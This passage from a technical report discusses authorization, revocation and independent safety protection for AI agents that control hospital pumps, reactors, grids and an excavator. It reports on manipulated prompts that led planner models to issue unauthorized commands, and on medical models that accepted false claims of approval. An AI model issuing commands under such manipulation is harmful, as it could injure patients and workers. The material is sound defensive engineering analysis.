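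| System | Task | Executes actions | Reported check on physical consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Planning power dispatch | Yes | None explicit |
| PowerAgent | Running grid workflows | Yes | None explicit |
| Grid-Agent | Correcting breaches of operating limits | Yes | Sandbox based on a language model |
| GridMind | Analysing the grid | Yes | None explicit |
| ChatGrid | Displaying data and answering questions | No | Not applicable |

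Three of the four systems that execute actions have no reported explicit check that calculates each command's effect before releasing it. Grid-Agent tests actions first, but Rafy argues that an environment simulated by a language model cannot certify how power will flow. Such a sandbox can get the physics wrong for the same reasons the agent can.

The comparison is limited because Rafy selected the examples to show the need for his own design, and a system's designers may have included a check without describing it. A system that "executes actions" may also do so only in a simulator, where a missing check matters little. The omission becomes dangerous if an operator later connects the same agent to real switches and assumes that its designers had dealt with safety.

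These systems are best treated as prototypes. Rafy's comparison does not establish that any of them has write access to a working grid. The spray-coating example shows that a language model can change a machine's values, but not that factories routinely allow this. Public bodies are still building ways to test such agents. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, a testbed developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and agents in power systems and other OT (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

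As with clinical agents, a vendor's statement that an agent is "deployed" in a plant does not show whether the agent advises an operator, prepares setpoints for the operator to release, or writes them itself. To judge the danger, an engineer needs to know which values the agent can write, what limits the controller places on them, and which trips would still work if the agent and its data were both wrong.

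## When refusal or revocation causes the harm

Stricter access rules also cause wrongful refusals, so a hospital cannot judge a rule only by the bad commands it blocks. The earlier infusion-pump calculation left out these refusals. It assumed that an agent made 365,000 rate changes a year and that wrongful permissions seriously harmed about 0.18 patients a year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a stricter rule halves that harm, sparing about 0.09 patients a year, but also refuses 1 in 1,000 needed changes, or about 365 a year. If 1 in 4,000 refusals causes serious harm, the refusals also harm about 0.09 patients a year, and the rule has no net benefit. If 1 in 1,000 does, the rule causes about four times as much harm as it prevents.

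### Locked out, expired and revoked

Suppose an agent in intensive care adjusts the dose of a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, using authority from the physician on duty. The physician's shift ends at eight, and the agent's authority ends with it. The next physician is busy with another patient and has not yet signed a new grant. At five past eight the patient's pressure falls, the agent requests a higher rate, and the record system refuses, so the pump keeps running at a rate that is now too low. The system has applied its policy correctly, but the policy leaves nobody in charge between shifts.

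A nurse could raise the rate by hand, but only if she knows about the refusal. If the system reports the error only to the agent, nobody at the bedside learns of it. The nurse may also be locked out, for instance after mistyping her password too many times.

A credential can also expire halfway through an operation. Suppose an agent runs a chemical reactor in which the reaction releases heat. It increases the feed, intending to increase the coolant flow a minute later, but its token expires between the two commands. The reaction now releases 500 kW while the coolant removes 400 kW. If the vessel holds 2,000 kg of liquid that needs 4 kJ to warm each kilogram by 1°C, the surplus heats it by

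100 kJ/s ÷ (2,000 kg × 4 kJ/kg°C) = 0.0125°C per second,

or 0.75°C a minute. A safety margin of 15°C would last 20 minutes at that rate, and less in practice because most reactions speed up as they warm. The first command was safe only because the agent was about to send the second.

Revocation is harder to plan for than expiry because it can come at any moment. Suppose a security analyst suspects that someone has hijacked an agent and revokes its access while it is lowering a steel beam from a crane. If the crane's controller keeps carrying out the last command, the beam continues to descend. If the controller stops every motor at once, the beam swings, then hangs until somebody with authority lowers it. The analyst cannot let a suspect agent finish the job, so another component or person has to bring the load to rest.

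### Fail-secure and fail-safe

A fail-secure system denies access when it cannot establish that a request is allowed. A fail-safe system goes to its safe state when something fails. An electric lock on a hospital's medicine room cannot do both in a power cut, because staying locked may trap someone in a fire, while unlocking could let a thief reach the medicines.

Refusing an agent's command does not necessarily stop the equipment, because a controller may keep using the last values it accepted. A designer therefore has to consider what happens both if the commands stop and if the equipment stops.

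| Equipment | If only the commands stop | If the equipment stops | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | It may finish its current stroke | The moving parts come to rest | Usually standstill |
| Ventilator | It keeps its last settings, which may no longer suit the patient | A patient who cannot breathe gets no air | Continued breathing support |
| Infusion supporting blood pressure | It keeps its last rate | The patient's pressure can fall within minutes | Continued flow at the right rate |
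| Reactor that produces heat | It keeps its last feed and coolant flow | The liquid keeps reacting, without cooling if the coolant pump has stopped too | Feed off, cooling on |

Stopping a press is usually safe because the danger comes mainly from its movement. But if someone's hand is trapped, the press may need to open, and a system that refuses the "open" command prolongs the injury. Stopping a ventilator or an infusion withdraws treatment that does something the patient's body cannot do for itself. In a chemical reactor, closing the feed valve leaves chemicals in the vessel, so the safe response is to stop one part of the equipment and keep another running.

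Letting certain protective commands through without a valid credential can reduce the conflict. For example, anyone can press a machine's emergency stop button without logging in. But this is only safe for commands that lead to a safe state in every phase of operation. If a ventilator accepted an unauthenticated "stop" command, an intruder could use it to kill the patient.

### Emergency access to records

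The technical safeguards that accompany HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, deal with lockouts by requiring organizations to establish "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (FindLaw, as of January 2025). *Access Controls* (Health.mil, 2022), a paper for the US military health system, lists this procedure as required but automatic logoff as "addressable", which gives organizations some freedom to adopt an alternative. The rules are therefore stricter about emergency access than about a feature that can lock a clinician out.

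The wording covers obtaining information, such as an unconscious patient's allergies, but doesn't grant emergency authority to change a dose or restart a pump. It also doesn't mention later review, which is central to how hospitals usually run such access. In *HIPAA Emergency Access Procedure*, a guide from a compliance company, Henry (2026) advises organizations to define when staff may use emergency access, who can activate it and how they prove their identity. Henry also recommends monitoring and recording the access, then withdrawing it once the crisis ends.

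These controls matter because anyone who can declare an emergency can get around the ordinary rules. A curious employee could open a celebrity's record, and an intruder with a stolen account could open thousands of patients' records. Reviewing access afterwards deters employees who fear losing their jobs, but it does little to deter an intruder and nothing to deter an agent. Review also works poorly when emergency access becomes routine, because a reviewer cannot easily find one improper use among hundreds of ordinary ones.

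Several of the medical models that Lee and colleagues tested accepted a false claim of approval, so an agent that could declare its own emergency might do so because of an instruction in a message. A hospital would do better to let a clinician declare the emergency through a channel the agent cannot write to, and to give the agent only the extra access the clinician chooses.

Later review also cannot undo an injection, as the Vanderbilt case showed. If a hospital extends emergency access to treatment, it should waive the check on who is asking but keep the pump's dose limits and the bedside alarms, because a doctor who bypasses a login can still type an extra zero.

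### Essential functions in industrial plants

Industrial security standards start from a similar concern. IEC 62443-3-3, which sets security requirements for industrial control systems, advises in its introduction against any security measure that could disable an essential service or function, and it counts emergency procedures among these (IEC, 2013). It adds that office security measures, as organizations often deploy them, can have this effect. The statement about essential services is a recommendation and appears outside the standard's requirements, but a later clause is devoted to supporting essential functions.

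The plant's owner has to decide which functions are essential. *Develop Secure High Availability Systems*, a manual from the industrial controller maker Rockwell Automation, describes them as the operations needed to maintain human safety, environmental protection, equipment health and availability. IEC gives engineering support as an example of a function that some sites may consider non-essential. A security measure may temporarily interrupt a non-essential function. Under this approach, a plant could lock an agent out of maintenance reports whenever a login looks suspicious, but not out of the only route for increasing a reactor's cooling.

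Many office systems lock an account after several failed logins to stop intruders from guessing the password. The manual for PLCnext, a family of industrial controllers, warns that after such an attack the lock would also keep out the legitimate user, even in an emergency that needs a quick reaction. An intruder could therefore stop an operator from acting without learning the password. MITRE ATT&CK's *Account Use Policies* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks and defences, advises organizations to consider how lockouts affect equipment that matters for safety or availability.

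ExecutiveGov reports that the US National Security Agency has urged owners of OT in national security and defence settings to adopt zero trust, with continuous verification of users, devices and communications. This would help against intruders like those in the Booz Allen tests, who relied heavily on default passwords and trusted connections. But if verification depends on a remote login service, a network failure can cause the system to refuse every legitimate command. IEC's principle allows continuous verification as long as essential functions keep working when the verification service fails, for example through a local controller or a panel that an operator can reach on foot.

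### Fallback modes in medical devices

Some medical devices already have to handle the end of automatic control. A physiologic closed-loop device measures a variable in the patient's body and adjusts treatment to control it. For example, a ventilator may change the oxygen it supplies in response to the patient's oxygen saturation. The relevant standard is IEC 60601-1-10. Its current consolidated edition (IEC, 2020) includes infusion pumps and ventilators among its examples of the parts that deliver treatment.

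FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) uses that standard's definition of a fallback mode, which is the mode or state the device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault". Because patients can be harmed by too much treatment or too little, the guidance allows fallback modes other than switching off, such as manual control or open-loop control, in which the device follows a preset programme without adjusting to the patient. An insulin system that loses its glucose sensor might return to a fixed background dose.

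The definition depends on a fault, and an expired credential may not count as one, because the sensor, pump and software may all be working as designed. But the FDA also tells manufacturers to consider loss of communication between components and cybersecurity threats as sources of hazard. A refused instruction and a broken connection have much the same effect on a pump that needs a new instruction every minute. A manufacturer could therefore list loss of authority as a trigger for the same fallback mode, and should do so explicitly so that nobody assumes the device will handle it.

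A fallback to manual control works only if someone can take over. The FDA warns that staff may pay less attention to an automated device, lose track of the patient's condition and lose the skill to treat the patient without it. It recommends that manufacturers who run clinical studies collect data on how users respond when the device enters a fallback mode. This guidance is not binding. Safe responses also differ between patients and settings. A handover that works in an operating theatre, with an anaesthetist beside the machine, may fail at home at night if no one is awake to take over.

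Investigators also need to know why the device changed mode. IEC's final draft of the standard's 2020 amendment requires a way to log the target value, the controller's output, the variable it controls and any other patient measurement it uses. This minimum list does not include whether the controller was authorized to act. A log limited to these items could show that the infusion rate failed to rise as the patient's blood pressure fell, but not that a login server had refused the command. Manufacturers that connect agents to such devices should also log each refusal, expiry and revocation.

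### Withdrawing approval from a loaded excavator

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an operator withdraws approval from a machine that is already moving. In its design, a language model proposes a task for an excavator, trusted software turns the task into a motion, and a gateway decides whether to release the motion to the hydraulic controller. The excavator was a simulated 30-tonne machine. The loaded tests used scripted proposals so that every version of the gateway received the same requests.

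AuthGuard-R, the robot system with two gates, compares an action with a signed mission. The excavator gateway goes further and ties each approval to one exact motion. It issues a lease, which is an authenticated, single-use record with an expiry time. The lease identifies the action, the generated motion, the machine's measured state and the version of the operator's instructions. If someone swaps in another motion, the lease no longer matches, even if the operator would have permitted that motion by itself.

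Time passes between approval and dispatch, about a second in the loaded tests. At dispatch the gateway checks that the lease is genuine, current and unused, and that the action, motion and instructions still match it. It checks again that the operator's authority stands. A software lock prevents a revocation from slipping in between this check and the release of the motion. Finally, the gateway measures how far the excavator's joints have drifted and refuses if the drift exceeds a tolerance,

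*ρ* = max(0, *m* − *v*Δ*τ*/2)

Here *m* is the smallest margin, expressed as a joint angle, between the machine's position and the limits of its joints and hydraulic cylinders at any sampled point of the planned motion. The second term is a reserve for movement between samples, where *v* is the highest sampled joint speed and Δ*τ* is the longest time between samples. The tolerance ranged from 0.096 to 0.115 radians, or about 6 degrees.

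The researchers ran 552 attack cases and 120 legitimate ones. The gateway released no unauthorized commands and accepted every legitimate one. A version that ran its full checks only at approval, and checked only the token at dispatch, released 120 unauthorized commands. Another version, which required the machine's state to match the approved state exactly, also blocked every attack but refused 24 legitimate cases because the machine had drifted by 4 mm. In the loaded tests, it would have refused all 52 delayed dispatches, although the largest drift was only 0.0033 radians. The exact-match requirement added no protection in these tests and would have made the excavator unusable.

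Two small language models also served as planners. Without a gateway, each produced 29 or 30 unauthorized commands from 30 manipulated prompts. The gateway blocked them all, but so did a simpler one that checked only mission limits and physics. This part of the study is therefore stronger evidence for checks outside the model than for tying approval to a motion.

After dispatch, a supervisor checks every 10 milliseconds whether the approval is still valid. If it isn't, the system calculates a stop in which each joint follows a fifth-degree polynomial, whose six coefficients are enough to match the joint's initial position, speed and acceleration and bring it to rest at a chosen position. The system tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds and uses the shortest that passes checks on joint limits, cylinder travel, hydraulic flow and acceleration. Where necessary, it also curls the bucket back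 to keep the soil in.

The researchers closed the dumping site at ten moments in each of four digging cases. They compared the full method with three alternatives: no supervision after dispatch, a stop without the curl, and freezing the target position, which commands the machine to hold still immediately.

| Response to closure | Most soil dropped in the closed site after closure during dumping | Longest time to settle when stopped mid-swing | Largest swing back | Peak swing torque, share of nominal limit |
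|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
| Freeze the target position | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 24.9° | 102% |
| Planned stop without the curl | 0.51 m³ | – | – | – |
| Planned stop with the curl | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 0.05° | 74% |

The excavator's approval was valid at dispatch, but without supervision it carried on after the site closed and emptied up to a full bucket there. Freezing the target and the full method both kept all the soil out when the closure came before dumping began. However, freezing the target in mid-swing made the loaded arm overshoot and swing back, and the swing motor ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds. The full method's planned stop avoided this, but it dropped more soil than freezing did when the site closed during dumping. No response could have kept all the soil out in that case, because some was already in the air.

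The best way to stop therefore depends on the phase of work and on why the operator closed the site. The planned stop let the arm swing as much as 33 degrees before stopping. That is acceptable if the aim is to keep soil off a piece of ground, but it could be fatal if a worker has walked into the arm's path. The checks on the stop do not cover people nearby.

All 96 supervised runs recovered with a new approval after the site reopened. However, the simulator paused the excavator while the software calculated each stop, which took a median of 142 milliseconds. A real machine would keep swinging or dumping during that time, so it would probably spill more than the simulated one did. In these tests the software always found an acceptable stop, but the method does not guarantee that one exists. The design also assumes that every actuator command passes through the gateway. That would not be true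 in a plant whose controllers accept commands from any device that can reach them.

### Specifying the response for each phase

For each operating phase, designers should specify what the equipment does when an agent's authority is refused, expires or is withdrawn. For the reactor described earlier, the specification might look like this:

| Phase | Command refused | Authority expires | Authority withdrawn |
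|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feed opens | Do not start | Do not start until the agent has a new grant | Do not start; tell the operator |
| Feeding | Alert the operator; close the feed if heating exceeds cooling | Close the feed and keep cooling | Close the feed, keep cooling and pass control to the operator |
| Feed closed, still reacting | Keep cooling under local control; alert the operator | Keep cooling under local control | Keep cooling under local control; block the agent until someone has investigated |

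The controller must be able to carry out these responses within the process safety time, without the agent's credential or the login service. Designers can also prevent some interruptions by having the system start a phase only if the agent's authority will outlast it. In the reactor example, the gateway could treat the increases in feed and coolant as a single operation and check the token's expiry time before allowing either. This check would not prevent an interruption caused by revocation, so the controller must still be able to close the feed and keep the coolant running.

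## Finding dangerous authorization errors before deployment

Specifying a response for each phase, as in the reactor example, works only for events the designers have thought of. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for dangerous events, and engineers can begin it before connecting an agent to any equipment.

### What a failure analysis can miss

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the most common methods. A team lists a system's components, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects up to the whole system. It then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiplies the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

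A list of component failures for an infusion pump might include a stalled motor or a sensor that misses an air bubble. But if staff have swapped two pumps without updating the inventory, an agent could raise the rate on the wrong one. The agent's token is valid, the server accepts the request, and the pump delivers the requested rate. A team that looks only for failures will miss this event because no component has failed.

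*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents of this kind. In one, a car rental company in Washington state had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move this way, so the devices disabled them during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device had worked as designed, but the result was a wrongful refusal for each driver of a disabled car.

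FMEA can cover some of these cases. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for software that can include security threats, such as an attacker posing as a measuring device. A hospital team could add "server accepts a request for the wrong patient's pump". But someone has to think of that entry, and FMEA examines only one cause at a time, while the swapped-pump error has two, an outdated inventory and an agent with permission to act on it.

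### Losses, hazards and control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding inadequate control as well as broken parts. Analysts use it to identify which commands could be dangerous, in which circumstances, and why a person or program might give them anyway.

In an invented example, an agent adjusts a patient's morphine infusion after surgery. A physician orders a range of rates. A nurse starts the agent, supervises it while caring for other patients, and can take over at any time. The agent may raise the rate temporarily, for instance while a physiotherapist helps the patient out of bed, and may pause the infusion if the patient's breathing slows.

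The analysis begins with losses, meaning outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable. Here they are death or injury, and avoidable severe pain.

Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This is closer to a hazardous situation in ISO 14971 than to a hazard, so morphine itself would not count. The example has two hazards:

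- Excess opioid: the patient has received more morphine than their breathing can tolerate.
- Uncontrolled pain: the patient is receiving too little morphine to control severe pain.

The team reverses each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system, such as "the patient must not receive more morphine than their breathing can tolerate". Listing both hazards keeps the team from preventing the first by refusing every dose.

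The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of each controller, what it controls, and what information it gets back. The authorization service belongs in the diagram because it controls what the agent can do.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What it must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Orders the drug and range of rates, ends the order | Patient's chart, nurse's reports | Whether the treatment still suits the patient |
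| Nurse | Starts or stops the agent, sets the pump by hand | Bedside observation, alarms, agent's status | Whether the agent is in control |
| Authorization service | Grants or withdraws the agent's authority | Orders, staff rota, pump inventory | Which patient is attached to which pump |
| Agent | Raises the rate temporarily, pauses the infusion | Breathing rate, oxygen saturation, pain score, pump rate | The patient's condition, and whether earlier commands took effect |

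The table already shows a weakness. The authorization service needs a record of which patient is attached to the pump, but its only source is an inventory that staff may forget to update.

### Four types of unsafe action

An unsafe control action is an action, or the absence of one, that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, and the team checks every control action against all four.

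| Type | Raise the rate temporarily | Pause the infusion |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not raise the rate when the patient is in severe pain and breathing normally (uncontrolled pain) | The agent does not pause when breathing falls below the limit (excess opioid) |
| Given | The agent raises the rate on a pump attached to a patient whom the order does not cover (excess opioid) | The agent pauses while the patient is in severe pain and breathing normally (uncontrolled pain) |
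| Wrong time or order | The agent raises the rate again before the last increase has taken full effect (excess opioid) | The agent pauses more than 30 seconds after breathing falls below the limit (excess opioid) |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps the higher rate after physiotherapy ends (excess opioid) | The agent ends the pause before breathing has recovered (excess opioid) |

Each entry describes the patient's true condition, not what the agent believes. An entry such as "The agent raises the rate because it has the wrong patient" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes, and the team might then overlook other causes. The team also keeps an entry when a safeguard already exists, because the hospital wants the agent to pause even if a bedside alarm would probably bring the nurse in time.

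### From causes to testable requirements

The team now works backwards from each unsafe action to a causal scenario, an account of how it could happen. The controller may follow a bad rule or use an inaccurate model of the patient's state. A correct command may also go wrong on its way to the pump, or the pump may not carry it out. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) groups these scenarios into four classes, according to whether the problem lies in the controller, its feedback, the path of the command or the controlled process. To include security, the team also asks whether an adversary could cause the same problem.

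Three of the unsafe actions in the example can have authorization causes:

- The agent raises the rate for the wrong patient because staff have swapped two pumps and the authorization service still uses the old inventory. This is a wrongful permission.
- The higher rate continues after physiotherapy because the agent's authority expired during the session. The server then refuses the agent's command to lower the rate.
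- The infusion continues while the patient's breathing slows because the agent's authority ended with the physician's shift. The server refuses the pause, which is a wrongful refusal.

The team turns each scenario into a constraint that a tester can check on a pump connected to a simulated patient. The times are again invented.

| Requirement | Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| The pump accepts an increase only if the wristband scanned since the line was last connected matches the patient in the agent's grant | Swap two pumps, leave the inventory unchanged, scan the wristbands and request an increase on each | Both rates stay the same, and the nurse gets an alert within 10 seconds |
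| Every increase has an end time that the pump enforces itself | Withdraw the agent's authority 5 minutes into a 20-minute increase | The pump returns to the earlier rate by minute 20 without another command |
| The pump accepts a pause from its assigned agent after the agent's authority expires, and stays paused until a nurse restarts it | Let the authority expire, then lower the simulated breathing rate below the limit | The infusion stops within 30 seconds, an alarm sounds, and only a nurse can restart it |

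The requirement to accept a late pause could let a misled agent leave a patient in pain, which is one of the unsafe actions in the table. The hospital might accept that risk because the alarm calls a nurse and a few minutes of pain is less serious than respiratory arrest. It might decide differently for a drug that maintains blood pressure.

The nurse's actions need the same analysis as the software's. For example, she might fail to take over after the agent loses its authority because her screen still shows it as active. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* lists over-reliance on automation and misunderstanding what the system is doing among the possible causes of unsafe actions. Designers could also require the screen to show the loss of authority within a few seconds, and test whether nurses notice it.

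### Deriving rules for an agent's tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter form of STPA to derive rules for an agent's tool calls. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using separate tools to list events, change them and send email. A user books a clinic appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then reveals the reason in an email to a colleague.

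The researchers start with the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so a leak or a delay would be a loss. They then ask which behaviour could cause each loss and write a requirement to prevent it. The agent must leave private information out of its emails unless the user authorizes sharing it, and it must promptly tell everyone at the meeting about a change.

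Software can enforce words like "private" or "promptly" only if they are turned into exact rules. The privacy rule limits where information may flow, so an email must exclude any data its recipient is not allowed to see. The notice rule sets the order of steps, so the next step after each change to an event must be an email to every attendee. A component outside the agent would enforce these rules by blocking some sequences of calls, requiring others, allowing safe ones automatically, and referring uncertain ones to the user.

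Required sequences are a useful addition to ordinary permissions, which can only stop an agent from acting. In the infusion example, a rule could require a fresh breathing measurement after every rate increase. If the agent failed to take one, the hospital would still need another way to alert the nurse or lower the rate.

The rules also depend on information about each tool and the data it returns. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP, the common interface between models and tools, should require labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. They acknowledge that an open market of tools would need a way to verify the labels.

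The idea was tested on a model of the system written in Alloy, a language for checking designs, by searching every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the search quickly found a sequence that leaked private data into an external email. With the rules, it found no violation, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees. This shows that the rules are consistent and allow useful work, at least within the model and the length searched.

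Doshi and colleagues did not run a language-model agent or build the component that would intercept its calls. They leave it to future work to measure how many risky interactions the process finds, how often it interrupts users, and how much useful work it prevents. They also plan to add labels for identity and scope, which could help detect excessive delegation of authority. Rules for an infusion would also need the patient's current breathing rate. The researchers suggest that some safety-critical settings may require very limited autonomy or no agent at all.

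### Starting from the worst outcome

STPA starts with a list of losses and works back to commands. Two industrial security methods also start with consequences, but they focus on severe physical events that someone could cause through a computer. Both predate agents built on language models, so they have to be adapted somewhat to analyze an agent's permissions.

Security review of a process hazard analysis (security PHA review) reuses work that many plants have already done. A process hazard analysis records what could go wrong in each part of a plant. The usual method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers deviations such as "no flow" or "high pressure" and lists the causes, consequences and safeguards for each. In the security review, a team checks each entry to see if an attacker could produce the cause and defeat every safeguard by computer. For an agent,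 the team can check if its credentials would let it do both, whether because of an attacker, a mistake or a bad instruction.

Suppose the worst outcome is the bursting of a reactor that has lost its cooling:

| Entry in the hazard analysis | Could the agent's access cause or defeat it? |
|---|---|
| Cause: coolant flow falls | Yes, by lowering the flow setpoint |
| Safeguard: temperature alarm and operator response | Yes, if the agent can change the alarm limit |
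| Safeguard: automatic trip that closes the feed and opens the cooling valve | Yes, if the agent can reprogram the safety controller |
| Safeguard: spring-loaded relief valve | No, it opens under pressure without a command |

If the relief valve can handle the full event, commands alone should not burst the vessel. The team must check the valve's capacity, because engineers may have sized it for a smaller release. If there is no adequate valve, the plant can add a safeguard that the agent cannot reach, remove some of the agent's access, or set stricter security requirements. The team should also check whether any safeguard needs a command that the access system might deny.

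Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), developed at Idaho National Laboratory, examines a small number of events in depth. An organization first chooses the events with the worst consequences, such as a water utility sending a toxic dose of chlorine to thousands of homes. It then maps the equipment, software, suppliers and staff involved in each event, and works out what access, knowledge and commands an adversary would need to cause it. Finally, it changes the design to prevent or interrupt the event.

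In the chlorine example, the team might find that a harmful dose requires a high pump rate for several hours and a disabled chlorine alarm. If the agent can set the pump rate and edit the alarm limit, one wrongful permission is enough to allow both. The utility could remove the agent's access to the alarm. It could also install a smaller pump that cannot deliver a toxic dose at any setting, which would protect the public even if the team overlooked another route to the controls.

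These methods suit agents because they begin with what the equipment can do, so the team doesn't have to predict what a model will decide. But they can miss hazards. If the original hazard analysis left out an event, a security review based on it will leave it out too. HAZOP teams often consider one deviation at a time, while an agent can make several changes at once. In the PLC tests, for example, the harmful condition was a high level combined with a high temperature. CCE's short list can leave out less dramatic injuries that happen more often.

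### How far to trust the results

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, in every comparison and at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method and Thomas is one of its leading teachers, and the only support they cite for the claim is workshop presentations.

Independent evidence is more mixed. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, applied the methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer. The students found the three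 methods about equally easy to use and understand. The experiment measured how many different requirements they wrote, but did not measure how many accidents those requirements would prevent.

Sulaman and colleagues found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for a car's collision-avoidance system. They studied only that system, and the lead researcher had already taken part in an STPA of it, which may have helped the later FMEA. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises other comparisons. Two studies of autonomous ships favoured STPA, while a study of automatic braking found advantages and disadvantages in all four methods tested. Several researchers recommend combining STPA with an older method. This is sensible for an infusion agent, since engineers can use FMEA to examine the pump's motor and sensors and STPA to examine who may command them.

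All of these methods depend on the analyst. Leveson and Thomas say their four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but this only means that every unsafe action fits one of them. If the team leaves a controller out of the diagram, nobody checks its commands. The maintenance account that edits a pump's drug library, for example, would be easy to forget.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can vary even with a fixed procedure. Five language models carried out STPA on an infusion pump, a car's emergency brake and a drone's landing system. The study's software made each model consider all four types of unsafe action for every control action it listed. The average number of unsafe actions per system still ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list isn't necessarily better, and human teams may vary less.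 But a hospital that used only one model could miss many hazards while appearing to have completed every step. The software also recorded eight truncated answers from DeepSeek V3 as "not applicable", so a reviewer would have to check the log to learn that those questions had no real answer.

People who know the work can correct some of these omissions, though this takes their time. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, four medical physicists led the STPA of a radiotherapy system with a hospital team made up mainly of two more physicists and two radiation therapists. A comparable team for the infusion agent would need a nurse who has used the pumps at night and someone who understands how the hospital issues and withdraws credentials.

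System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies worst cases but does not estimate how likely they are. It can show that refusing a request to pause a pump could kill a patient, but not whether this would happen once a year or once a century. A hospital needs that estimate to decide how reliable the pump's own protection must be.

An agent's open-ended behaviour also makes the analysis harder. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the steps of STPA map clearly onto conventional engineered components but need reinterpretation when a trained neural network makes the control decisions. The team cannot inspect the agent's decision rule for flaws, but it can still list the commands that the pump accepts and analyse each one, regardless of why the agent might send it.

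That list stays manageable only if the agent's tools are narrow. "Pause this infusion" is one control action, but a tool that runs any program on the pump server could produce thousands. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents built for a specific task because they consider precise safety requirements hard to write for general-purpose agents. Even a narrow agent's analysis can become outdated, since MCP makes new tools easy to add. The hospital should repeat the relevant parts of the analysis whenever it gives the agent a new tool, widens a permission or changes the model.

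## Protection that does not depend on the agent

Nobody can predict every command an agent might send, so engineers also need equipment that prevents injury whatever the agent does. Functional safety is the discipline of designing such equipment. Its central rule is that protection against a controller's errors must not fail from the same causes as the controller. If a program sets the coolant flow to a reactor, the plant should not rely on the same program to shut the reactor down when it overheats, because the fault that lowered the flow may also prevent the shutdown.

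An independent trip that acts on temperature closes the feed whether the controller went wrong because of a wrongful permission, a prompt injection, a software bug or an operator's slip.

### The Therac-25 accidents

AECL, a Canadian company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received the full beam.

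Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, ran entirely under software control and lacked many of the hardware interlocks used on earlier models. On two earlier models, software only made the machine more convenient to operate by hand. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The operators were authorized to treat these patients, but in some of the accidents, keystrokes entered within a very short interval triggered a software error that left the machine wrongly set up. The older Therac-20 contained one of the same errors, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam.

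The beam was so strong that it overwhelmed the machine's dose-measuring chambers, which then showed a low reading. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and claimed to have made the machine 100,000 times safer, but more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner find the claim hard to justify because numerical safety estimates of this kind leave out software, which is difficult to quantify.

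In February 1987 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using it for routine treatment. AECL had proposed software corrections, but the FDA also wanted a hardware interlock on the turntable because it could not find every way the software might fail. The eventual changes included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. The circuit works even if nobody has found the error that caused the pulse.

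Leveson and Turner advised keeping standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An engineer assessing an agent's access therefore has to trace how each interlock works, because a relay that closes a valve offers little protection from an agent that can edit the program driving the relay.

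Separate hardware may not protect against errors in the requirements, such as a condition that nobody considered. If one team wrongly decides that a reactor is safe up to 180°C, it may build that mistake into both the controller and the trip. The Therac-25 accidents do not illustrate this limitation well because coding errors were unusually prominent in them, but according to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements.

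### The functional safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that use electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, illustrate the standard's approach with a diagram that separates the equipment, its control system and its safety functions. Their examples of safety functions are an emergency stop and a protective stop.

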